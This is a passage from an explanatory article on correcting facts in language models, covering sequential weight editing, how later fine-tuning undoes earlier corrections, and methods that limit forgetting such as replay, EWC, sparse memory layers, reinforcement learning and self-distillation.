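The fastest version updates A⁻¹ and the weights from their previous values, so small rounding errors build up. On Qwen3-8B, it scored 81.2% after 10,000 CounterFact edits, against 91.3% for batch editing. Recomputing the inverse each time raised the score to 88.2%. Only a version that recalculates the weights from the original ones at every step matched batch editing. It keeps a second running total, B, the sum of rkᵀ over all edits, and sets the weights to W₀ + BA⁻¹. B is the same size as the original table.

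Liu and colleagues report that the fastest version of their method made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in 9 hours, compared with 15 to 28 hours for older methods. The version that matches batch editing is slower. A developer who releases corrections weekly could avoid most of the extra work by adding each correction to the totals as it arrives and recalculating the weights once a week.

### Ten thousand corrections to Qwen3-8B

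The results below come from the version that matches batch editing, applied to CounterFact one fact at a time.

| Edits | Edited question (success) | Reworded question (generality) | Unrelated question (locality) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 72.5% |
| 3,000 | 96.7% | 52.6% | 10.7% | 72.5% |
| 5,000 | 95.7% | 51.6% | 9.9% | 72.5% |
| 7,000 | 94.2% | 50.5% | 9.4% | 72.5% |
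| 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.8% | 70.5% |

The model did not collapse and its general knowledge barely changed, but success still fell by 7.5 points, to 91.3%. Making the edits one at a time can't be the cause, because computing all 10,000 together gives the same success rate. More likely, success fell because the same weights have to hold more and more edits.

About half the reworded questions failed even after 1,000 edits. If the Lindholm's correction behaved like these, a visitor who phrased the question differently would have roughly an even chance of getting the new closing day. Results were better on ZsRE, where 84.5% of reworded questions were correct after 10,000 edits.

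Locality was low throughout, but the scores probably do not measure what Liu and colleagues say they do. They define locality as the share of unrelated questions on which the model keeps its original answer. By that definition, 11.3% would mean that nearly nine in ten answers had changed, and methods that change the model very little should score close to 100%. Yet on Llama 3 8B, GRACE scored only 21.6% even though it leaves the original weights unchanged. SERAC, another external memory, got the same score although none of its edits worked. The score may instead count how often the model's top answer matches the dataset's correct one, which even an unedited model might rarely achieve.

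Without a score for unedited Qwen3-8B, it is unclear how much damage the first 1,000 edits did. But between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, locality fell by 2.5 points, more than a fifth of its already low score at 1,000 edits.

The Llama 3 8B results allow a comparison with methods that leave the original weights unchanged. These scores are also for 10,000 CounterFact edits.

| Method | Edited question | Reworded question | Unrelated question |
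|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 100.0% | 13.8% | 21.6% |
| WISE | 97.2% | 22.5% | 15.8% |
| MEMOIR | 78.1% | 40.2% | 21.5% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 100.0% | 51.2% | 21.1% |
| AlphaEdit, batch-equivalent | 92.5% | 71.4% | 20.8% |

Editing the weights scored highest on reworded questions and less than one point below GRACE on unrelated ones. Liu and colleagues were testing their own method, and scores for GRACE and WISE have varied widely between papers. But the advantage on reworded questions is large, and editing the weights adds no computation when the model answers.

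### Does correcting in sequence have to be worse?

Sequential correction doesn't have to be worse than joint correction when the editor can express both as the same least-squares problem. A and B are sums, so the order in which their terms arrive doesn't affect the result. Earlier sequential methods were worse because of how they combined a new correction with the old ones.

Exact equivalence requires that the keys and residuals stay fixed and that each edited layer have its own independent objective. The original MEMIT doesn't meet the second condition because it edits layers in order, so a change in layer 4 alters the keys that reach layer 5. Liu and colleagues tested their update in this setting on Qwen3-8B with 10,000 edits, taking the target values either from the original model or from the model as edited so far.

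| Method | CounterFact success | ZsRE success |
|---|---|---|
| Standard MEMIT, all edits together | 92.1% | 91.3% |
| One at a time, targets from the original model | 89.7% | 88.8% |
| One at a time, targets from the edited model | 93.8% | 98.3% |

Losing exact equivalence lowered performance by about 2.5 points when the targets were fixed. With updated targets, sequential editing did better than batch editing, by 7 points on ZsRE. The joint solution is optimal only for the targets it receives, and an editor that takes the effect of earlier changes into account can choose better targets. Taking targets from an edited model therefore isn't harmful in itself, at least when the editor recalculates the weights from the original ones.

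*More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports another case in which earlier edits helped. The study examined editors that rescale each new edit's activations and gradients using their average and spread across all edits so far. Two such editors stayed stable over 20,000 edits in 200 steps, but collapsed without the rescaling. The second half of the edits worked better when the editor had already made the first half than when it started with the second half. Ma and colleagues attribute this to early edits giving the editor better estimates of what a typical edit looks like, which keeps later changes small and limits their overlap.

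One of those editors, RLEdit, whose update procedure is itself trained, did much worse in Liu and colleagues' experiment. It scored 88.0% after 300 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B and zero after 6,000. Batch size may explain the difference, since Ma and colleagues changed the weights 200 times, while Liu and colleagues changed them 6,000 times. A developer who can wait for 100 corrections before editing may therefore avoid some of the damage.

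Joint correction also has a weakness when facts change. Suppose the Lindholm stops closing on Tuesdays, so its output should return from 1 to 0 while its key stays the same. A joint solution that includes both corrections gives 0.5, the average of the old and new values. A simple sequential edit gives 0, because the latest correction overrides the earlier one. The batch-equivalent method can also give 0, but only if the developer first subtracts the old correction's terms from A and B, which requires a record of which corrections are still true.

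## How later training undoes earlier corrections

The best editing methods keep a running total of earlier corrections to protect them, but ordinary training just continues on new examples each round. Suppose a developer trains a model on the Lindholm museum's new closing day and then on nineteen other corrections, one after another. In the closest published test of this situation, models afterwards answered between 1% and 46% of questions about the earlier facts correctly, depending mostly on how the researchers wrote the training examples.

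### Why new training changes old answers

Large models forget for the same basic reason as the small networks that French described. Similar questions rely on overlapping weights, and the loss covers only the new examples. If the model learns the Lindholm's new day by making "Tuesday" more likely for every museum, the loss falls as much as it would if only the Lindholm answer changed, and it doesn't rise when answers about other museums become wrong.

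Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain when new facts push many old answers in the same direction. Like Kaplan and colleagues, they treat the model as a memory that links keys to answers, with one key for each question. Questions about closing days resemble each other whichever museum they concern, so part of every key is common to all the facts. If that common part gives any two keys an overlap of α, training on new facts moves the internal state of every old fact at a rate of roughly

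−α δ̄,

where δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. When the new answers are varied, their errors point in different directions and δ̄ is close to zero. When the new answers have something in common, the errors agree and all the old facts move together.

For example, suppose an old key overlaps with each of 100 new keys by 0.1 because of the common part, plus or minus a random amount of about 0.1. If the errors agree, the common contributions add up to 10, while the random ones mostly cancel, leaving about 1.

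Palit and colleagues tested this by training a small model on invented biographies, then on new people whose cities and employers never appeared in one group of the old biographies. Recall of that group collapsed, partly recovered without further training on it, and then declined slowly. When the researchers subtracted the average shift from the model's outputs, the collapse disappeared but the slow decline remained. The shared shift had hidden many facts at once, while changes specific to each fact gradually erased them.

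The recovery depends on normalisation, a step that rescales the model's internal states to a fixed size. Because the size is fixed, a large common shift leaves less room for the information that distinguishes one fact from another. The model needs that information to learn the new facts individually, so further training reduces the shift.

Developers can't rely on this recovery. In OLMo 2 1B, an open model trained on real text, old facts recovered when the new ones paired invented people with random employers and cities, but never when the new ones linked real products to their manufacturers. Palit and colleagues suggest that a product's type gives a clue to its manufacturer, so the common shift keeps helping the model predict the new facts and training doesn't remove it. Many real corrections probably contain similar clues.

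### Twenty facts, one at a time

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught twenty invented facts to Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. Most of the facts contradict common knowledge, such as that a metal called zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a new LoRA adapter and merged it into the weights before starting on the next.

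The researchers compared two kinds of training data. Repeated-statement training used the same sentence in two fixed formats. Varied-example training used 24 examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, scenarios that showed a consequence, and contrasts with the ordinary rule. They then tested the model with five types of question it had not seen in training.

| Type of question | Example | Right answer |
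|---|---|---|
| Recall | How does zorvathine change phase? | It melts below −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What happens to it below −10 °C? | It melts |
| Application | How would you make solid zorvathine liquid? | Cool it |
| Composition | Could a zorvathine container hold liquid nitrogen? | No, the cold would melt it |
| Counterfactual | How does its response to cooling differ from an ordinary metal's? | It melts |

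Strict grading required an answer to the question. Lenient grading also accepted a correct statement of the fact that didn't answer the question. Under lenient grading, the original model scored 4% without the relevant fact in its prompt and 91% with it.

After training on repeated statements of a single fact, models scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient grading than under strict grading, so they could often recite the fact without being able to use it. With varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. Eight times as much training on the repeated sentence didn't consistently improve results on the harder questions. But training on 24 differently worded recall and paraphrase prompts reduced the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points, even though the prompts didn't work through any of the consequences that the test asked about.

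The researchers also tried distillation. The teacher was a copy of the model with the new fact in its prompt, and the model being trained learned to match the teacher's probabilities without seeing the fact. In the off-policy version, it trained on answers the teacher wrote in advance. In the on-policy versions, it trained on its own answers. The table shows strict accuracy on the first nineteen facts, excluding counterfactual questions, after the model had learned all twenty.

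| Training method | Strict accuracy on earlier facts |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, repeated statements | 1% |
| Off-policy distillation | 13% |
| On-policy distillation, forward KL | 27% |
| On-policy distillation, reverse KL | 31% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, varied examples | 46% |

All three distillation methods used the varied prompts. Forward KL gives more weight to answers to which the teacher assigns high probability, while reverse KL gives more weight to those to which the model being trained does. With a second set of invented facts, O'Neill and colleagues got 2.9% for repeated statements and 36.8% for varied examples.

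These scores don't measure retention exactly, because the model may have got some questions wrong straight after learning the facts. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) gives a more direct figure. A model learned four sets of 500 facts in turn, and after the last set it kept 31% of its original recall of the first set. All 2,000 facts used the same template, so the sets probably overlapped a great deal.

The invented facts resemble real corrections in that both contradict what a model has learned. But an invented fact, such as a metal that melts when cooled, conflicts with much more of a model's knowledge than a real correction, such as a museum's new closing day. Qwen3-4B is also small by current standards, and larger models may lose less.

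### Why the later examples matter more

O'Neill and colleagues then tested whether a model retains a fact because of how it was trained on that fact or because of the training that follows. They taught the model one of 24 facts and then the same ten later facts, varying the training data for each stage separately. The table shows strict accuracy on the first fact after both stages.

| Training for the original fact | Later facts as repeated statements | Later facts from varied examples |
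|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy by 37.6 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 28.9 to 46.3. Using them for the original fact changed accuracy by −2.4 points, with an interval that includes zero. Writing 24 good examples about the Lindholm will help the model use that correction now, but won't protect it from a badly written correction added next month.

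Varied examples may have preserved old facts partly because they changed the weights less. In this experiment, 24 training steps on one sentence moved the weights further than 24 steps on varied examples, and O'Neill and colleagues did not control for the difference.

Alternatively, the model may learn to produce the new sentence whatever the question, since nothing discourages this when the training data contains only one sentence. Varied examples require different answers to different prompts, so the model has to keep using the question. Both explanations could be true, and an experiment that matched the size of the weight changes would help to tell them apart.

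Reducing overlap between the LoRA updates did not clearly help. O'Neill and colleagues used O-LoRA, which penalises a new adapter for reading from the same directions in the model's activations as earlier adapters. The penalty reduced the average overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale where 1 means identical. Strict accuracy on application and composition questions was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, but with three runs this difference is too small to establish an improvement.

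The penalty had little overlap to remove. Two random sets of 16 directions in Qwen3-4B's 2,560-dimensional internal state would have an expected overlap of 16/2,560, or about 0.006. The penalty also doesn't address the interference directly. A new adapter changes an old answer if the old question's activations pass through it, which can happen even when the two adapters share no directions.

Testing a model after correcting the first fact can give some warning that later training will undo earlier corrections. Across 15 combinations of training data, method and update type, those with a larger gap between lenient and strict accuracy after one fact tended to have lower accuracy on earlier facts after twenty (rank correlation −0.68). A developer could therefore reject some unsuitable methods without running a long sequence of corrections.

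### Lost access or erased knowledge

A model that can no longer answer a question may still store the fact. If so, the developer might be able to restore access to many corrections at once instead of retraining the model on each one.

To look for traces of forgotten facts, O'Neill and colleagues measured the log-probability that the model gave to one sentence stating each fact. They rescaled it so that 0 was its value before training and 1 was its value just after the model learned the fact. With repeated statements, they found 54 cases, each a fact in one of three runs, in which the model failed every question about that fact after training on the twentieth fact. In these cases, the model kept a median of 69% of the original gain in log-probability.

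The model's wrong answers also suggest interference. Of 327 wrong answers about these facts, 225 (68.8%) contained content from a fact learned later. The main text says these answers gave the newest fact, but the appendix says the figure covers any later fact.

This suggests that the facts survived, but the evidence is indirect. Training on twenty odd sentences might make similar sentences more probable in general, which could account for some of the remaining gain. O'Neill and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not show that anyone could recover the forgotten facts.

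When Palit and colleagues removed the strongest single direction from each weight update in OLMo 2 1B, the model again recalled most of the facts it had lost, including those that had stayed hidden after training on real products. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The repair supplied no information about the old facts, so the weights must still have held them. The repair also lowered recall of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the repaired model recalled more old facts than an unrepaired one with the same accuracy on the new ones.

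Later training can also make whole tasks inaccessible. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, argue that performance often drops because a model no longer applies its knowledge to the task, not because it has lost the knowledge. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, tested questions that models had answered correctly before later training but not after it. They used a program to search for a meaningless string to add to each question, and adding these strings restored the right answer in more than 90% of cases.

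That figure may overstate how much the models retained. For each question, the program searched separately for a string that would make the model produce either the right answer or the start of a correct explanation. Some tasks had only two or three possible answers, so a long search might find a string that produced the right one by chance. Running the same search on questions the models had never been able to answer would show how often this happens.

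Surviving knowledge is also a problem for someone correcting hallucinations, because the false answer may survive too. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) searched models edited with ROME and MEMIT for a single set of weights that they could zero out to undo many different edits. In three models, zeroing between 4.5% and 15.3% of one edited layer made the model prefer the original answer again for 68 to 82% of edits not used in the search. The edits seem to work by producing a strong signal that draws the attention of later layers away from the old fact. If the Lindholm edit worked this way, "Monday" would still be in the weights, and later training that weakened the signal could bring it back.

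Some forgetting is harder to reverse. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained models on Korean text and studied the output embeddings, the rows of weights that help determine how likely each token is. If a token never appears as a right answer in the new data, each training step lowers its score slightly. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, rescales these small but consistent changes into nearly full-sized updates. Freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients prevented 31 to 51% of the forgetting in five of the six settings tested.

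But editing the affected rows after training recovered less than 5% of the loss. The rest of the model may have adapted to the changed rows, so repairing them alone no longer helps. The result shows that finding where damage began isn't enough to undo it, but not that the knowledge is gone. Changes to these rows can't explain the forgetting in O'Neill and colleagues' main experiment, because their LoRA adapters left the output embeddings unchanged.

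### Damage to general skills

Sequential training can damage a model's general abilities as well as earlier corrections. O'Neill and colleagues tested their models on 40 mathematics problems, 40 exam questions from MMLU and 20 tests of following a requested format. After they had taught the models twenty facts using varied examples, the average score had fallen from 81.0% to 62.3%. Training with varied examples preserved earlier facts best, so a developer who checked only those facts would have missed this loss.

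The models also became worse at using facts supplied in the prompt. Their accuracy on application and composition questions about new invented facts fell from 83.3% to 73.9%. Still, when the prompt included the twenty trained facts, the models answered 77.4% of such questions about them correctly, compared with about 46% when they relied on their weights alone. Adding a correction to the prompt can therefore help a damaged model, but it won't restore the lost skills.

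Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, studied three models with about a billion weights each. They trained one LoRA adapter on three tasks in turn, using 500 examples of each: classifying central bank statements, answering school science questions and solving arithmetic problems. They also used KL divergence to measure how far each model's predictions had drifted from the original model's on a fixed set of other prompts.

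| Model | Average accuracy before training | After all three tasks | Change on earlier tasks since learning them | Drift (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 38.0% | 59.1% | +3.0 points | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 42.5% | 48.5% | −5.2 points | 3.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 40.4% | 32.0% | −19.3 points | 8.0 |

The starting averages follow from the gains Paula and colleagues report for each task. Two of the three models were better at the tasks overall after training than before, and Qwen even improved on earlier tasks while learning later ones. Gemma ended up worse, so the same procedure can evidently help one model and harm another of about the same size.

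Forgetting does not explain all of the damage, because training on arithmetic immediately made every model worse at arithmetic, by 11 to 21 points. The examples gave only the final number, so the models may have learned to answer without working through the problem. If so, the fault was in the training data and would have done harm in a single round of fine-tuning too.

The drift measure is only a rough guide to lost skills. Across both task orders, models that drifted further tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.68. But in the reversed order alone, the correlation was only −0.29 and could easily have been due to chance. High drift is a reason to run more tests, but it doesn't show which skills a model has lost.

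### Is continual correction harder for general models?

These losses could be a reason to build narrower models. Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) argues that continual learning gets harder as a model becomes more general, and that the difficulty grows faster than the scope of the model's knowledge. All of a general model's knowledge has to stay consistent after each update, so any update may break something unrelated. A model that covers only insurance claims has less to damage. The essay predicts that companies will use thousands of specialised models. Baseten has a commercial interest in that outcome, since it builds infrastructure for running such models. O'Neill is an author of both the essay and the twenty-fact experiment.

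The experiment offers limited support for the argument. Training on twenty narrow facts damaged the model's mathematics and other general skills, as the argument predicts, but the experiment did not compare models that differed in generality. With the same starting model, changing the training examples raised accuracy on earlier facts from 1% to 46%, so generality can't explain most of the forgetting in this experiment.

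Findings differ on whether larger models forget more. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023) found that forgetting became more severe as models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion weights, perhaps because the larger ones started with better scores and had more to lose. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) summarises several earlier studies in which larger models forgot less.

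Newer experiments help explain why size can protect knowledge. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trained models with between 4 million and 4 billion weights on ordinary text mixed with new tasks. The larger models learned rare, complex tasks that the smaller ones missed, and their updates for different tasks interfered less with each other. In a simpler experiment, small networks lost what they had learned about a rare task before they saw it again, while larger networks kept more.

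A model's spare capacity may matter more than its breadth. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained models with 6 million weights mainly on English and then taught them Spanish, with a penalty for changing their earlier predictions. A model trained on 20 tokens per weight could learn Spanish without getting worse at English, but one trained on 17,000 could not. This gives some support to Baseten's claim that it is harder to add knowledge to a fuller model. But larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same pre-training loss, so a developer can offset the problem by using a larger model.

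In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Lampinen (2026) objects more broadly that developers already train large models in several very different stages, which would not work if each stage erased most of what came before. Lampinen, who also co-wrote Huang and colleagues' study, argues that scale and pre-training have greatly reduced interference without eliminating it. The success of these stages is good evidence that large models can keep learning. But the stages use large, varied datasets, so they are weaker evidence about what happens when a developer trains on one correction at a time.

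Specialisation could increase some kinds of interference. Kaplan and colleagues found that new place names did more damage the more closely their internal representations resembled those of real cities. In a model used only for museums, almost every correction would resemble the others, so the Lindholm's new hours might be more likely to disturb another museum's. The model's owner would have fewer skills to preserve and to test after each update, since it might not matter if the model became worse at mathematics, for example. But the evidence does not show that narrower models forget less of what they need to know.

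## Training methods that forget less

A developer who trains a model on the Lindholm museum's new closing day can limit forgetting by continuing to train on the old data, limiting changes to the weights that matter most to earlier answers, leaving nearly all of the weights unchanged, or preserving the model's own way of answering. Methods of the last kind preserve general skills best in recent tests, but researchers disagree about whether they are also best for correcting single facts.

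### Keeping old examples in the mix

The simplest method is replay, which mixes old training examples with the new ones, so that the loss rises when old answers become wrong.

Replay can work with very little pre-training text. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025), Bethune, Grangier and colleagues fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on 12 kinds of text, including emails, computer code and mathematics. Across 1,500 runs, they varied the share of pre-training text in the fine-tuning data from 0 to 5% and measured how much the loss on pre-training text rose. A share of 1% prevented most of the forgetting and hardly affected how well the models learned the new text.

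They found that the rise in loss closely follows

A · D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E,

where D is the number of new tokens available, N is the number of weights and p is the share of old text. The other letters are constants that depend on the kind of text. Replay multiplies the model's size by 1 + Bp in this formula. For mathematics, B is about 9,100, so 1% replay limits forgetting as much as making the model 92 times larger would. For Wikipedia articles, which resemble the pre-training text and cause less forgetting anyway, the factor is only about 4. With the fitted values of α, 1% replay removes about 96% of the first term for mathematics and half of it for Wikipedia.

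These figures describe average loss on general web text, which would hardly change if a model forgot one museum's hours. A random 1% of the pre-training text would almost never mention the Lindholm, so the developer has to replay the earlier corrections themselves to protect them. The amount of training then grows with the number of corrections. If 100 corrections arrive each week and the developer trains on all the corrections so far every week, a year takes 137,800 training examples instead of 5,200. Replaying a small sample takes less computation, but the model then trains on each old correction less often.

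The old examples also have to be varied. Bethune and colleagues found that when they had few old tokens and repeated them many times, the model memorised them and forgot more of the rest. The developer has to remove outdated examples too, or replay will keep teaching the model the Lindholm's old day.

### Protecting the weights that matter most

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) doesn't replay old examples. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, reason that a large network can perform a task equally well with many different settings of its weights. A good solution to a new task therefore probably exists near the solution to the old one. To find it, training minimises

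new loss + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)².

Here θ_i is a weight, θ*_i is its value after training on the old task, and λ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty pulls each weight back towards its old value like a spring with stiffness F_i.

F_i measures how sensitive the old answers are to weight i. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) gives the usual definition, which is the average, over the old data, of

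(∂ log p(answer | question) / ∂θ_i)².

If a small change to a weight hardly alters the probabilities of the old answers, F_i is close to zero and training can change the weight freely. A sample of old data is enough to estimate F_i. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), 200 images were enough for networks that classify small photographs.

The two-number memory used earlier to explain fact editing shows how EWC can help. The Lindholm has the key (1, 0), and after its correction the weights are (1, 0). Its output depends only on the first weight, so with a squared-error loss F is 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second. The output for the gallery, whose key is (0.6, 0.8), must now be brought back to 0. EWC leaves the first weight alone and changes the second, and the resulting weights, (1, −0.75), give the correct output for both museums.

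EWC does worse in the opposite order. Suppose the weights start at (0, 0), and the correct outputs are 0 for the gallery, which the model already gives, and 1 for the Lindholm. The weights (1, −0.75) would give both correct outputs, because the two changes cancel out for the gallery. But EWC penalises each weight separately, so it penalises both changes even though they cancel out. With F = (0.36, 0.64) and λ = 1, the resulting weights are about (0.74, 0), which give 0.74 instead of 1 for the Lindholm and 0.44 instead of 0 for the gallery. This matters for language models because many weights contribute to each answer.

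In the original experiments, EWC let a network learn a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently, while its error rate grew only modestly. A penalty that protected every weight equally preserved the first task better than no penalty, but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. EWC also helped a game-playing program learn several Atari games in turn, whereas with ordinary training it never retained more than one. The program also had other help, including a few separate weights for each game.

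Results for facts in language models are less encouraging. In Kaplan and colleagues' tests, protecting important weights prevented much less forgetting than self-distillation did.

### Changing only a few weights

LoRA trains few weights, but the model uses them for every question, so a correction about the Lindholm can still affect an answer about chemistry. Sparse memory fine-tuning is designed to limit each change to the questions that need it.

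*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) replaces one of a model's feed-forward layers with a memory layer, a large table of slots. For each token, the model looks up the slots whose keys best match its internal state and combines their contents. The model had 1.3 billion weights and a memory of one million slots. Training every slot that a new fact used still caused severe forgetting, because some of those slots also served general purposes such as grammar.

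They therefore scored each slot by

(share of the new batch's lookups that use the slot) × log((number of background batches + 1) / (number of background batches that use the slot + 1)).

The background is 1,000 batches of ordinary pre-training text. A slot that every background batch uses scores zero, however often the new fact uses it. If only nine background batches use a slot, the logarithm is about 4.6. Training then changes the 500 slots with the highest scores, which are 0.05% of the table.

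Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, filling each batch with rewordings of a single fact. They then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. Its scores fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning, although all three methods learned the new facts about equally well. The model without a memory layer knew few of the NaturalQuestions answers to begin with. Versions that training had barely changed scored about 0.14 out of 1, so the large percentage drops are small in absolute terms.

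Most existing models have no memory layers. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) added them to Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a very small model, and trained it on medical exam questions. Perplexity in the table measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so an increase means the model got worse.

| Method | Medical exam | Trivia questions | Perplexity |
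|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse memory | +2.5 points | −0.4 points | −3% |
| LoRA | +4.6 points | −6.3 points | +18% |
| Full fine-tuning | +5.4 points | −9.3 points | +44% |

Sparse memory forgot almost nothing but learned only about half as much. Gupta and colleagues tried only one learning rate for each method, so LoRA with a lower rate might have given a similar result. Lin and colleagues varied the settings, and sparse memory still gave the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) also reports that sparse memory learned quickly and forgot little, while full fine-tuning learned less and badly damaged the model's mathematical ability.

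How the developer adds the memory also matters. When Gupta and colleagues replaced existing layers with it, the model lost 5 to 8 points on trivia and gained only about 1 on the exam. The figures in the table come from adding the memory alongside those layers, which made the model about 10% larger.

Similar corrections could still interfere with one another. Ordinary web text rarely discusses museum opening hours, so slots that the model uses for any museum's hours would get high scores, and each new museum correction might overwrite them. Adding earlier corrections to the background text might protect those corrections, but the ordinary text should stay in too. When Lin and colleagues used only the trivia questions as background, the model forgot much more of its other knowledge.

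### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Reinforcement learning can preserve old skills even when nothing in the training explicitly protects them. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they trained dozens of models with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and with reinforcement learning, to compare models that had learned the task equally well. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure.

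As the reinforcement-learning models improved at the new task, their scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. The SFT models also improved, but their other abilities declined, most severely in mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a measurement that would predict the forgetting. The best was the average, over questions x from the new task, of

KL(π₀(· | x) ‖ π(· | x)),

where π₀ is the starting model and π is the trained one. A developer can compute this without any old data, because it uses only new questions.

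Reinforcement learning on language models takes a lot of compute, so the researchers tested the idea thoroughly on a small network. They trained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many solutions were equally good. The KL divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, whichever training method they used. Changes in the weights explained much less, at 58% even when they weighted each change by its importance, as EWC does. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

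That is only a correlation, but a further experiment supports a causal link. In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which set of correct labels was closest to the network's original answers. The network forgot less after SFT on those labels than after reinforcement learning. The choice of training answers therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm.

Reinforcement learning finds solutions close to the original model because it is on-policy, meaning that it trains on the model's own answers. Suppose a model gives three correct answers about the Lindholm with probabilities of 10%, 4% and 1%, and is wrong the rest of the time. Rewarding only correct answers raises all three in proportion, to about 67%, 27% and 7%. Of all the distributions that are always correct, this one is closest to the original model, with a KL divergence of log(1/0.15), or 1.9. If an SFT dataset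 contained only the third answer, learning to give it every time would mean a divergence of log(1/0.01), or 4.6.

These figures measure KL by comparing the new model with the old, which is the opposite direction from the best predictor of forgetting. In the digit task, this direction predicted forgetting almost as well, explaining 93% of the variation.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes another explanation, based on the direction of the KL divergence. SFT minimises KL(target ‖ model), which penalises the model for giving low probability to any answer in the dataset. To cover all those answers, the model may have to take probability away from old behaviour. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL(model ‖ target), so it can move the model towards one good answer and leave the rest unchanged. This can't be the whole explanation, because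 SFT on the closest labels caused the least forgetting.

Negative examples don't seem to be necessary either. On the chemistry task, on-policy training that only reinforced right answers preserved old skills about as well as the full version, which also discouraged wrong ones. Adding wrong answers to training on a fixed dataset didn't produce the same benefit. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the advantage mainly to on-policy data. In its experiments, training only on data from the starting model still caused severe forgetting, but having the current model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data could be enough to reduce it. This takes less compute than generating new answers at every step.

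Nobody yet knows why a large change on new questions damages old abilities, and Shenfeld and colleagues had not tested the relationship in the largest models. Reinforcement learning also has trouble correcting a fact when the model rarely gives the right answer. If the right answer is "Tuesday" and the model gives it once in 1,000 attempts, eight attempts will include it less than 1% of the time, so there is usually nothing to reward. Even the closest model that always answered correctly would be far from the original on that question, with a KL divergence of at least log(1,000), or 6.9.

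### Learning from a copy with the answer in its context

Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) keeps the on-policy part of reinforcement learning but doesn't need the model to find the right answer by chance. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher's context contains the question and a demonstration, which is an example of a good answer. The student's context contains only the question. Each training step works as follows:

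1. The student writes an answer to the question.
2. At each token of that answer, the program computes the student's and the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token.
3. Training adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
4. The program moves the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's, by 1 to 5% of the difference.

For the Lindholm, the student might write "The museum is closed on Mondays." The teacher, which has the museum's notice in its context, gives "Tuesdays" a high probability after "closed on". Training raises the student's probability for "Tuesdays" at that point. Reinforcement learning would only have indicated that the answer was wrong.

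The last step is a compromise between keeping the teacher fixed and replacing it with the latest student. The student improved less with a fixed teacher, which didn't benefit from what the student had learned. Using the latest student as the teacher made training unstable, as small random changes fed back on themselves.

The demonstration also changes the teacher less than SFT changes a model. On the tool-use task, the model solved 42% of the problems without a demonstration, while the teacher, given the right one, solved all of them. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after SFT. The student therefore learns from a teacher that is accurate and relatively close to the student's starting point.

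Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B separately on three skills and averaged its scores on six general tests. The original model averaged 65.5%.

| New skill | Accuracy on skill, SFT | Accuracy on skill, SDFT | General tests after SFT | General tests after SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 66.2% | 70.2% | 53.4% | 64.5% |
| Tool use | 63.2% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 65.4% |
| Medical reasoning | 35.5% | 40.2% | 60.2% | 65.4% |

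Models trained with SDFT learned more in every case and lost at most one point on the general tests. When one model learned all three skills in turn, it kept the earlier ones under SDFT, but under SFT it lost much of each skill once training moved to the next.

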